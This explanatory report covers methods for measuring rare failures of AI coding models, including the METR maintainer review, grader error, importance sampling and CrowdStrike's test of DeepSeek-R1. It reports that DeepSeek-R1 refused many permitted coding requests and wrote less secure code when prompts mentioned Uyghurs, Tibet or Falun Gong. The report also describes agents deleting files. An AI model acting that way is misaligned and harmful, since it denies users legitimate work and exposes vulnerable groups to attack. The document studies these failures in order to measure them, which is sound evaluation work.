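An audit that looks only at failed tasks will find tests that are too strict and miss most of those that are too weak. For severe failures, weak tests are worse, because nobody has a reason to inspect a dangerous patch that passes.

The SWE-bench Pro audit found some weak tests, which check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. The agent-assisted review found them in 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks. Weak tests were the engineers' most common complaint on 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. Both figures may be too low because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts.

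A more direct check is to ask a project's maintainers whether they would accept a patch that passes the tests. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes such an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 95 tasks. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch, and asked them to ignore missing tests.

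Maintainers can be inconsistent too, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were still not good enough to merge. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower when graded by the maintainers than by the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while the maintainers accepted patches for about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

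The adjustment is uncertain because the human acceptance rate comes from only 47 patches, which gives it a margin of error of about 13 points either way. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Repeating the calculation with 55% and 81% in place of 68% gives a gap between 16 and 30 points, so the tests look too lenient across that range.

Some rejected patches only ignored the project's style, while others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem. Only patches with those bugs count as wrong results, and even these bugs are rarely severe. METR cautions that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Newer models may do better.

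METR also looked for the opposite error. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches, from 27 tasks, that had failed the tests. They found a wrongly rejected patch on only one task. This can be consistent with OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct solution, while METR counted correct solutions that the tests actually rejected. A patch for a faulty task is often wrong anyway. METR's sample was also small and not random. Even if it had been random, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true share of up to about 19%.

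### Why grader error sets a floor

Suppose a coding agent's true rate of severe failures is 0.1% per run. The grader catches 90% of them and wrongly fails 2% of good runs. In 100,000 runs, we would expect the following results.

| | Flagged by the grader | Passed by the grader | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good runs | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| All runs | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

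The observed failure rate is about 2.1%, more than 20 times the true rate, and only 4% of the flagged runs are real failures. Because of false alarms, an agent that never failed would still have an observed rate of 2%, and extra runs would not lower it.

The floor also makes improvement harder to detect. If the developer reduces the true failure rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, the observed rate falls only from 2.09% to 2.01%. An evaluator would need about 500,000 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With a perfect grader, roughly 11,000 runs of each would be enough.

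A 2% false-alarm rate does little harm when the evaluator wants to know whether an agent solves 60% or 70% of its tasks. But most reported failures will be false alarms if the evaluator is looking for a failure that occurs much less often than 2% of the time.

### Reviewing, sampling and correcting

The most useful remedy is to have people review every flagged run. In the example, this means reading 2,088 records, which would take about 174 hours at five minutes each. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they remove all 1,998 false alarms and leave 90 confirmed failures.

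In practice, reviewers may have less to read than this suggests, because false alarms often come from particular tasks rather than occurring at random. A test that requires a function name missing from the task description will reject the same good solution every time. Once a reviewer repairs that test, its false alarms stop in every later run.

Reviewers also make mistakes. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers marked 49 more tasks as broken than the agent-assisted review did, and METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their projects had once accepted. People will probably agree more often about whether a folder is gone than about whether code is good enough to merge. But if reviewers wrongly confirmed even 1% of the false alarms, they would add about 20 failures that never happened to the 90 real ones.

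Reviewing flagged runs won't find the ten failures that the grader missed, so the evaluator has to audit some of the runs that passed. Random sampling is slow because the missed failures make up only about 1 in 9,800 passing runs. An auditor who checked 1,000 random passes would have a 90% chance of finding none of them. By the 3/n bound, that result would still be consistent with nearly 300 missed failures among all the passing runs, three times as many as the grader caught.

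A better way to measure the grader's detection rate is to plant known failures. An evaluator could take 100 runs, make each one delete something it shouldn't, and count how many the grader flags. If it flags 90, its true detection rate is probably between 84% and 96%. Dividing the 90 confirmed failures by these rates gives a total of 94 to 107, which is precise enough for most purposes, though this range ignores chance variation in the number of failures itself. The main risk is that planted failures are easier to detect than natural ones, which would make the evaluator overestimate the detection rate.

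Instead of reviewing the flagged runs, the evaluator can correct the observed rate with a formula. If q is the observed failure rate, s the share of real failures that the grader catches, and f the share of good runs that it wrongly fails, then

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

where p is the true failure rate. Rearranging this gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

With q = 2.088%, s = 90% and f = 2%, the formula returns the correct 0.1%. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests, and it works well when the condition is common. When failures are rare, a small error in f changes the estimate greatly. If the evaluator uses 1.9% for f instead of the true 2%, the estimate more than doubles, to 0.21%. If the evaluator uses 2.1%, the estimate is negative.

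Measuring f to within 0.1 points would take about 75,000 runs already confirmed to be good, and an error of that size would still be as large as the failure rate. Reading 2,088 flagged runs is much less work. The correction is therefore mainly useful for failures the grader misses, after people have removed the false alarms.

### Incoherence: finding errors without a reference program

All of these remedies require someone to know what a correct result looks like. For a new request, there may be no tests and no correct program to compare with. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) instead compares a model's programs with one another. If two programs for the same task return different answers to the same input, at least one of them is wrong.

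They define incoherence as the probability that two programs, independently generated for the same task, disagree on a randomly chosen input. To estimate it, they had a model write ten programs for each task and produced 1,000 inputs by altering the examples supplied with the task. For each input, they ran two of the ten programs, chosen at random, and recorded whether the outputs differed. Their estimate is the share of inputs for which the outputs differed.

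This gives a lower bound on the error rate E, the probability that a generated program returns the wrong answer to a random input. Two programs can disagree only if at least one is wrong, and each is wrong with probability E. The probability that they disagree, called the incoherence, is therefore at most 2E, so the error rate is at least half the incoherence. If two programs disagree on 12% of inputs, the error rate is at least 6%.

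The experiment covered 16 models and two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Of the tasks where the programs made errors, they disagreed with one another on 66% in HumanEval and 69% in MBPP. Ranking the models by incoherence gave almost the same order as ranking them by correctness, with correlations above 0.9. This suggests that evaluators could compare models on new problems without writing reference solutions, which would also reduce contamination.

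The numerical bound was far below the actual error. On MBPP, the average incoherence was 12%, which guaranteed an error of at least 6%, but the actual error was 30%. On HumanEval, the guaranteed minimum was 2.8% and the actual error was 10.5%. Even on MBPP tasks where all the sampled comparisons agreed, the programs were wrong on 19% of inputs on average.

The bound is loose because programs can share a mistake. Suppose one program in ten gives a certain wrong answer and the other nine are right. Two randomly generated programs disagree 18% of the time, which gives a minimum error of 9%, close to the true 10%. If nine in ten give the same wrong answer, the disagreement rate and the minimum stay the same, but the true error is 90%. If all of them give it, the incoherence is zero. The measure may therefore miss consistently wrong patches like those Mehta found from GPT-5.

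Generating more varied programs helps somewhat. With GPT-4o on MBPP, the share of faulty tasks detected rose from 40% with two programs per task to 72% with ten and 81% with fifty. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1, which makes the model's choices more random, increased the share detected from 54% to 81%. Using a hundred times as many inputs added only about six percentage points.

Valentin and colleagues say that their method never produces false alarms, but the proof assumes that each input has exactly one correct output. When a request is vague, two programs can give different outputs and both be acceptable. The researchers also warn that the results may not carry over to more complex tasks or to languages other than Python. They suggest applying the idea to agents but didn't test any.

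Comparing return values isn't enough to catch severe failures, because two programs can return the same answer while one also deletes a folder, and two programs with the same security flaw can agree on every ordinary input. An evaluator could also compare the files left behind by several runs of an agent. If nine runs keep a folder and the tenth deletes it, the evaluator can easily see the difference without any tests. When failures are independent and rare, the bound is also nearly exact, because almost every disagreement involves a single faulty run. But this method can only detect a failure that occurs in at least one of the runs. If an agent deletes the folder once in 10,000 runs, the chance of seeing a deletion in ten runs is about 0.1%.

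## The same request from different users: CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

Extra runs and better graders only improve the estimate for requests that are already in the test. Evaluators usually word each task one way and leave out who is asking. Real users describe the same task in different words and languages, and often mention facts that have nothing to do with the code. These differences can change how often a model fails, and an average over all users doesn't show which of them get worse code.

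CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese startup DeepSeek, wrote insecure code more often when the prompt mentioned topics that are politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet, even though those topics were irrelevant to the task. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about flaws in AI-generated code.

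### The experiment

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, including databases and cryptography. They put the irrelevant details in the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's request. The plain version was "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". Other versions added a type of customer ("for a financial institution"), a political detail ("based in Taiwan", "run by Uyghurs"), or both. The researchers ran each task five times with each of the 121 versions, for a total of 30,250 runs per model. The models returned code as text and did not act as agents.

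Another language model graded the security of each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check this grader, one person scored 85 randomly chosen responses. The grader identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

With the plain prompt, DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of runs. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, reports 16% for one of the Western open models in the comparison. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2%, a relative increase of 43% that CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%". Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a complete answer in its reasoning, while the Western models almost always wrote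 the code.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community. The site worked and had a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but it did not check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see the members' data. When the researchers repeated the request, every site had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords with weak protection or none. Sites for a football fan club had milder flaws, but CrowdStrike gives no figures for them.

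CrowdStrike says it doesn't know the cause, but it thinks DeepSeek probably didn't deliberately train the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training for this may have taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad. The researchers suggest that this association then affected the model's coding, as in emergent misalignment, where training a model in one narrow behavior makes it behave badly in unrelated tasks.

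### Weaknesses in the evidence

The Tibet result is less certain than it looks. Each version of the prompt had 250 runs, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable responses. If the plain prompt also had 250 runs, the difference is 8 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. But the researchers compared 120 versions with the plain one, and about six of those comparisons would reach the usual 5% significance level by chance. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it corrected for this. The Tibet difference also seems to be one of the largest, and the largest of many noisy differences is usually an overestimate. The rate for all prompts that mention Tibet would be stronger evidence, because it would combine many more runs, but CrowdStrike doesn't give it.

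The comparison also changes both the type of system and its location. Models may write less secure code for any industrial control system, and the account has no separate rate for one without a location. It also omits how the same words affected the Western models' code. The word "Tibet" is rare in programming, so its effect may have little to do with politics. Testing an equally unusual but uncontroversial place, such as Bhutan, would help separate the effect of political sensitivity from that of rarity.

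Nobody appears to have repeated the coding experiment independently. The closest test, in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), used 100 questions about topics sensitive in China instead of coding tasks. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed significantly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but answers from a copy hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. CrowdStrike ran the raw open model, so its figures may not apply to every service that offers DeepSeek-R1.

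The experiment is still a good reason to vary irrelevant details in a security test. If 1% of requests had a vulnerability rate of 27.2% and the rest had 19%, the average would be 19.1%, which is too close to 19% for the difference to be noticed.

### Wording, skill and language

Small changes in wording can have much larger effects on security. Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *From Model to Breach*, asked CodeLlama 34B for a small web page that greets visitors by name. One prompt began "create a Flask web application with a single route", and a paraphrase used the words "featuring a solitary route". All 25 runs of the first prompt produced code that lets an attacker insert a malicious script into the page. None did with the paraphrase, because the model happened to use a function that makes visitors' input safe by default. Most prompts in the study were less sensitive to wording.

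Typing errors in a prompt can also change the code a model writes. Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2025) added typing errors to prompts, swapped words for synonyms and paraphrased whole requests in *Prompt Variability Effects On LLM Code Generation* (also circulated as *Code Roulette*). They compared the structure of the resulting programs on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). Heavy typing errors reduced the similarity to about 0.3, while synonyms and paraphrases reduced it less. The code changed least on old exercises that the four models had probably seen in training. On 22 new, open-ended tasks, similarity was only about 0.7 with unchanged prompts, and it fell below 0.5 when just 10% of the prompt was changed. Tests built on familiar exercises may therefore underestimate how much wording affects the code. They didn't check whether the programs worked.

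Less experienced users also tend to leave out details that an engineer would include. StudentEval (2023) was an early benchmark made of beginners' prompts. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites work by Feldman and Anderson, who found that even a little training in computer science improved both people's prompts and the code they got back. In an appendix, Paleyes and colleagues had a language model write requests as four imaginary users. For a bicycle shop's database, the two software engineers got a user table with a password field, but the English teacher and the astrophysicist did not. When the teacher asked for financial reports, ChatGPT returned instructions and no code. The researchers used only one prompt per user and task, so these examples don't show how often such differences occur.

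Studies of users' native languages give mixed results. *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts* (2026) found accuracy gaps between the best and worst language of 3.6% to 6.6% for open models and 2.7% to 15.6% for closed ones. In *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts* (2026), Chinese prompts gave more correct Python code than English ones on one benchmark, and no language was consistently best for Java. For code comments, however, *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) reports that one model wrote them correctly 81% of the time in English and 11% in Chinese.

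Language may also affect whether users notice a failure. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), beginners who grew up without English understood 68% of the prompts they read, compared with 88% for those who grew up with only English. Someone who misunderstands the request is less likely to notice that the code does the wrong thing.

Simply describing the user seems to matter less. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,055 programming problems with 18 invented user profiles, combining three nationalities, three genders and two levels of experience. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 67.6% of the problems when given no profile, and its score was 0.2 to 3.6 percentage points lower with one. The drop averaged about 2.2 points for junior profiles and 1.1 for senior ones. Only the largest drop, for a junior non-binary developer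 from India, remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

All 18 profiles scored lower, but Gupta and colleagues compared them all with the same single run without a profile, so every profile could look worse if that run was lucky. With GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy instead rose by 3.4% to 5.7% for every profile, although a fifth of that model's answers were missing, mostly on hard problems. The researchers found no consistent differences in security between profiles.

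Invented profiles can't replace real users. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) cites a finding that users simulated by language models match real behavior on only 6–8% of the measured aspects of style. Gupta and colleagues also gave every profile the same problem statement, so they could not detect effects of differences in phrasing. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) avoids both problems by testing code security on requests from real ChatGPT conversations.

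### Code that works and can still be attacked

Functional tests check that code gives the right result for inputs the programmer expects, so they can miss the unexpected inputs that an attacker looks for. For example, a program that reads GIF images can pass all its tests and still crash on an image with a width of zero, because it divides by the width. An attacker could use such an image to take down a website that accepts uploads.

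This flaw once existed in a widely used image library and is the basis for one of the 145 tasks in the *A.S.E 2.0* benchmark (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026). Each task comes from a real vulnerability in an open-source project. The researchers removed the vulnerable code and asked six models to write a replacement from a description of what it should do, with no mention of security. They ran functional tests on each result and then replayed a known attack.

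When the models were given only the file they had to complete, 56.9% of their programs passed the functional tests, but just 12.6% also withstood the attack. So 78% of the programs that passed the functional tests were exploitable. The rate is probably much lower for ordinary requests, because every task comes from code in which programmers had already made a dangerous mistake.

Only 2% of programs were both correct and secure in tasks about access control, compared with 16% in tasks about memory errors. Access rules differ between projects, and the model often can't infer them from a single file. In a medical records system, for example, any logged-in user could change a patient's record, and the rule that should have prevented this was in another file.

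The user's existing code also affects the security of what the models write. Showing the models the relevant safeguards from elsewhere in the project raised the share of secure programs from 12.6% to 24.8%. But adding one existing piece of code with the same flaw raised the share of exploitable programs by 6.3 percentage points, even when the models were also shown the safeguard. Two users can therefore make the same request and face different risks because one has an older, less secure project. Coding agents can search the whole project, but they found the relevant safeguard in only 27–36% of runs, and 9% of their searches mentioned a security concept.

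Yu and colleagues also compared their attacks with static analysis, which looks for dangerous patterns without running the code. Static analysis missed 40% of the programs that the attacks broke and flagged 27% of those that survived. Gupta and colleagues relied on static analysis, so they could have missed differences in security between their profiles. Replaying the original attacks also missed some insecure programs. On a sample of the tasks, variations of those attacks broke 7.3% of the programs that had seemed secure.

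### Weighting flaws by severity

Some flaws let an attacker take over a server, while others only reveal which version of a program it runs. Security teams commonly rate flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Vallez and colleagues combine this severity with how often a model produces the flaw. For each request, they write ten paraphrases and calculate

exposure = log₂(average of 2^S × P × R)

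where S is the typical severity of that type of flaw, P is the share of valid programs that contain it, and R is how likely users are to word the request that way. The average covers the original request and its paraphrases, and negative results count as zero. A second average of the same kind, over all the requests, gives the model's score.

Weighting flaws by severity can reverse a ranking. Of the seven models, CodeLlama 70B had the highest share of vulnerable code (32%) but the best score (3.9), because many of its flaws were of the least severe type in the study. CodeLlama 34B had a lower share (24%) but the worst score (4.9).

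With base 2, each extra point of severity counts as twice the harm. Suppose one model produces a flaw of severity 9 in 1% of runs, and another produces a flaw of severity 6 in 10% of runs. If R is 1, the weighted values are 5.1 and 6.4, so the second model looks worse. With base 10, the first model would look 100 times worse. Vallez and colleagues acknowledge that security practitioners often object to treating these ratings as a measure of expected losses. This is another reason to report a separate failure rate for each level of severity.

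A standard rating also can't account for who gets hurt. The missing login check in the Uyghur website would be the same type of flaw on a football fan site, but a leaked membership list could do far more harm to the Uyghurs.

### When a small group has half the failures

Suppose a coding agent fails severely in 0.1% of sessions for most users and in 5% for a small group. The small group might write in a language the model handles badly, or give the agent wider permissions. In a million sessions, we would expect the following results.

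| Users | Sessions | Failure rate per session | Severe failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 980,000 | 0.1% | 980 |
| Small group | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 0.198% | 1,980 |

The average of about 0.2% matches neither group's failure rate. The small group accounts for 2% of sessions but just over half of the failures. If the test tasks all resemble the large group's requests, the evaluator will measure a rate of 0.1%, half the true average. A random sample of all sessions avoids this bias, but 1,000 sessions would include only about 20 from the small group, and there is a 36% chance that none of those 20 would fail.

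The remedy is to give the small group a larger share of the test runs than its share of use, report a separate rate for each group, and then combine the rates, weighted by each group's share of use. The table shows three ways to divide 10,000 independent runs, with approximate 95% margins of error in percentage points.

| Runs from large group | Runs from small group | Margin for small group's rate | Margin for overall rate |
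|---|---|---|---|
| 9,800 | 200 | ±3.0 | ±0.09 |
| 8,770 | 1,230 | ±1.2 | ±0.07 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | ±0.6 | ±0.09 |

With a proportional sample, the small group's 5% could easily be measured as 2% or 8%. An equal split makes that estimate five times as precise and barely affects the overall rate. The middle row gives the most precise overall rate, and a proportional sample would need about 15,000 runs to match that precision.

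Weighting is essential here. With the equal split, we would expect 5 failures from the large group and 250 from the small one. Dividing 255 by 10,000 gives a failure rate of 2.55%, about 13 times too high. The correct calculation multiplies each group's rate by its share of sessions:

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% = 0.198%

Each group's share comes from the usage distribution. If the small group actually accounts for 3% of sessions, the overall rate is about 0.25%. Separate rates for each group stay useful longer than the overall rate because the developer can recalculate the average when the mix of users changes.

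An evaluator can usefully separate only so many groups, because with more groups, more of them will seem different by chance. A surprising result therefore needs a second test with new runs. The evaluator also has to think of the right groups in advance. CrowdStrike notes that political triggers were fairly easy to anticipate in a Chinese model, and that other models may have their own triggers. When nobody knows which requests are risky, the evaluator has to search for them, and can then use similar weighting to estimate a very small failure rate from the results.

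## Searching for the inputs that fail: the five-nines study

Kim and colleagues use an automatic search to find the inputs on which a model tends to fail, then estimate the overall failure rate from them. They want to distinguish a model that is right 99.9% of the time from one that is right 99.999% of the time ("five nines" to engineers). The first model fails 100 times as often, with 1,000 failures per million questions instead of 10, though they describe the gap as an order of magnitude. With ordinary sampling, it takes about 10 million runs to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 10% of that rate.

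The experiments used school mathematics problems. Kim and colleagues name code generation as future work, so anything said about code here is by analogy.

### Failures that cluster

The problems come from GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Kim and colleagues turned nine of them into templates with blanks for names and numbers. In one, a farmer has x hectares with k pineapples on each and harvests every n months, and the model has to work out a year's harvest. Filling in the blanks gives roughly 100,000 versions of each problem, and a formula gives the right answer to each.

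The researchers tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered every version 16 to 40 times. The researchers stored the answers, then drew K of them at random and took a majority vote. A failure is a wrong or tied vote, so one wrong answer doesn't count if the others outvote it.

Most failures involved a few particular values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss's failures occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. In a problem about the ratio of sugar to water in coffee, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the water term was 1, because the model needlessly converted a cup into teaspoons. In a problem about a harvest, Gemini repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

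### The cross-entropy method

The study uses the cross-entropy method, an established technique for estimating rare events, to find such values without anyone having to guess them in advance.

1. Draw a batch of versions at random, with every value of every blank equally likely, and run the model on them.
2. Keep the versions that fail. If none do, draw another batch in the same way.
3. For each blank, calculate how often each value occurs among the failures. The number 35 might occur in 80% of failures, though it fills that blank in only 11% of versions. In later rounds, weight the failures to undo the earlier shifts in sampling.
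4. Move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards these frequencies. The probability of drawing 35 rises from 11% to 18%.
5. Repeat for ten rounds. If the frequency stays at 80%, the probability of drawing 35 reaches about 56%.
6. For the final sample, draw 10% to 50% of the versions from the original distribution and the rest from the new one.

The method takes small steps because an early batch may contain only one or two failures and miss other kinds. It also adjusts each blank separately. If a model fails on 35 × 43 and on 20 × 17, the search will waste some runs on 35 × 17, but this doesn't distort the final estimate.

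### Correcting the estimate with weights

The new sample contains far too many failures, so each result needs a weight, as it did when a small group of users got extra test runs. Oversampling and weighting individual inputs in this way is called importance sampling:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ 1[failure on xᵢ] × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of runs, xᵢ is the input in run i, and Σ sums over the n runs. 1[failure on xᵢ] is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it doesn't. Input xᵢ has probability p(xᵢ) of being drawn in normal use and q(xᵢ) in the test. If the test draws an input 100 times as often as it normally occurs, each failure on it counts as a hundredth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as q is above zero for every input that can fail.

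Suppose all failures lie in 1% of inputs, and the model fails on those 5% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.05%. The evaluator wants a relative standard error of 10%, meaning a standard error one tenth the size of the rate itself. For ordinary sampling, the number of runs needed is

(1 − 0.0005) / (0.0005 × 0.1²) ≈ 200,000

If the evaluator tests only the risky 1%, the failure rate in the test is 5%, and the number falls to

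(1 − 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.1²) = 1,900

About 95 of these 1,900 runs fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.01, so the estimated failure rate is 95 × 0.01 / 1,900, or 0.05%.

This reduces the number of runs by a factor of about 105, but that figure leaves out the runs needed to find the risky 1%. A first batch of 2,000 random runs would contain one failure on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. If the evaluator spends 40,000 runs to collect about 20 failures before narrowing the search, the total reduction is closer to fivefold.

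### When the search misses some failures

Now suppose the model also fails on the other 99% of inputs, once in every 5,000 runs. The true overall failure rate is then about 0.07%. An evaluator who tests only the risky 1% will still estimate it at about 0.05%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.04% to 0.06%. The interval excludes the true rate, and more runs in the same region would only make it narrower.

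The evaluator therefore has to spread some of the runs over all inputs. If 10% of the runs are spread this way, a failure outside the risky region gets a weight of 10, and the formula is right on average again. But the estimate from a small test can still be far off. Out of 1,900 runs, only about 190 are spread over all inputs, and there is a 96% chance that none of them finds a failure outside the region. The estimate then stays near 0.05%. In the other 4% of tests, a single outside failure raises the estimate to about 0.58%, eight times the true rate.

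The table shows how many runs it takes to reach a relative standard error of 10% in this example, without counting the search.

| Share of runs spread over all inputs | Weight of a failure outside the risky region | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 407,000 |
| 50% | 2 | 83,000 |
| 87% (the best split) | 1.15 | 54,000 |
| 100% (ordinary sampling) | 1 | 143,000 |

Even the best split reduces the number of runs needed by only a factor of 2.6, because 28% of the failures lie outside the region. If just 10% of the runs are spread out, the method is worse than ordinary sampling. Large savings are possible only when nearly all failures are in places the search has found, and the evaluator can't be sure of that beforehand.

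### Failure rates and savings

The table gives the estimated failure rates for five of the nine templates, using votes of 16 answers. The figures in brackets are the savings over ordinary sampling when 10% of the final sample came from the original distribution.

| Problem | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | gpt-oss-20b (low) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish lengths | 0.061% (16×) | 0.025% (3.8×) | 0.033% (5.3×) |
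| Dice | 7.2% (1.9×) | 2.6% (2.7×) | 0.34% (11×) |
| Popcorn | 4.5% (1.2×) | 0.37% (1.9×) | 2.6% (1.0×) |
| Harvest | 0.31% (17×) | no failures | 0.095% (156×) |
| Juggling | 0.11% (11×) | 0.052% (2.8×) | no failures |

All three models are more than 99.9% accurate on the fish problem, yet Qwen fails 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss. This supports the researchers' view that easy benchmarks can still distinguish between models. However, they write that all error rates are well below 1%, which isn't true of the dice and popcorn problems.

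The 156-fold saving is an outlier. Across all 52 combinations of model, template and number of votes at this setting, the median saving is about 2.8-fold and the second largest is 17-fold.

Gemini's failures on the harvest problem show why the savings vary so much. With 16 votes, nearly all of them involve 35 × 43, which occurs in 1 of every 540 versions, and the vote is wrong on about half of those. With only four votes, the overall failure rate rises to 0.87% and the saving drops to 1.06 times. Even if the model always failed on 35 × 43, those versions would account for only about a fifth of the failures. Extra votes remove the scattered errors, leaving the systematic ones that the search can find.

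This is a problem for coding agents because voting across runs can't undo a deletion, so the relevant failure rate is that of a single run. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work less well without voting. For the two models they tested with four votes, the median saving was only 1.6-fold.

The savings are also somewhat overstated because the researchers chose the best batch sizes after seeing the results. They dropped settings whose confidence intervals missed the true rate too often, which they could check only because they had stored answers to every version.

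The lowest nonzero failure rate in the study is 0.017%, which is 17 times the 0.001% that five nines allows. For model-template pairs with no failures, Kim and colleagues give an upper bound of 0.00053%, which would meet the standard. But this bound treats a million draws as independent, when they all reuse stored answers to about 100,000 questions. Treating each question as a single independent observation gives a bound of about 0.005%, which doesn't meet the standard.

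### What the method would need for code

An evaluator would first need templates for coding tasks, with blanks to fill in. One template might be "delete the log files older than N days in this folder", and its blanks could include the folder's name, the agent's permissions, and whether the folder contains links to other places. The search might then find that the agent deletes the wrong files when a folder name contains a space. It can't find failures that involve something the template leaves out, such as an agent misreading a vague request.

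The second requirement is a reliable automatic grader. In the mathematics problems, a formula gives the right answer. For file deletions, a program could compare the files before and after each run. False alarms would do more damage than usual because the search would treat them as failures and steer later runs towards inputs that trigger more of them.

Once an agent has written a program, grading it takes little compute. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) ran 48 agent-written programs on a million inputs each. Twenty-seven never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. This method measures the reliability of finished programs very precisely, but each new request to the agent still requires a full run.

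The hardest requirement is probably knowing how often each kind of input occurs in real use, because the weights depend on it. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by making all values equally likely. Their 0.095% failure rate for Gemini therefore applies to the template and is weak evidence of the rate actual users would see. If 35 × 43 came up in 1 of 100 questions instead of 1 of 540, the failure rate would be about 0.5%.

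### Rare outputs from the same prompt

Wu and Hilton (2024) had already used importance sampling on tiny language models, with one to four layers, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often a random input would make a model output a given word or word fragment next, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Two of their methods searched for inputs that produce the given output, and two extrapolated from the model's internal activity. The search methods were more accurate overall.

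But for the rarest outputs, a search often finds no suitable input, so the estimate falls to zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, address this by splitting a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, they could split a one-in-a-billion event into nine successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. They apply this to the model's internal activity instead of its inputs. In their tests, one of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods tended to overestimate rare probabilities, which made it the better choice when an underestimate would be much worse than a false alarm.

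Later researchers kept the prompt fixed and looked for rare failures among the model's possible answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered chat models to make harmful answers more likely, then weighted the answers to estimate how often the original model would produce harmful ones. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained the altered model specifically for this kind of estimation and measured probabilities as low as one in a billion. The danger of agents deleting production databases partly motivated their work, but they tested only rare events in text written by two small models.

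Long answers are difficult for these methods because an answer's weight is a product over all its tokens, the pieces of text a model writes one at a time. If the altered model makes each token just 1% more likely, a 1,000-token answer gets a weight of about 1/21,000. Small differences between answers can therefore produce huge differences in weight, and a few answers may dominate the estimate. A coding agent can write many thousands of tokens in one run.

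Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested this approach on code. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to avoid insecure code, and wanted to know how often it still wrote some. In one task, the model has to write code that compares two secret tokens (here, access codes). An ordinary equality test is insecure because its running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand runs usually contained no failures, and directly counting failures to measure the rates before and after training took a few hundred thousand runs.

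Before the model wrote each token, they calculated how the security training had changed the probabilities and shifted them in the opposite direction, past their values before the training. At the strength they chose, 124 of 1,024 runs failed. They then used importance sampling to estimate the trained model's failure rate without the shift. They also estimated it by assuming that the logarithm of the failure rate changes in a straight line as the shift gets weaker, and extending that line to zero shift. Of 41 straight-line estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly counted rate.

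Importance sampling also did well on single expressions, where there is usually only one way to fail. On whole functions, it sometimes missed one of the ways to fail. In one encryption task, direct counting gave a failure rate of about 12 in 100,000. The importance-sampling estimate was 1.3% of that rate, and its 95% interval reached only 2% of it. The altered model had produced none of the failing programs that direct counting found. On another task, one rare failure with a very large weight made the estimate 11 times too high.

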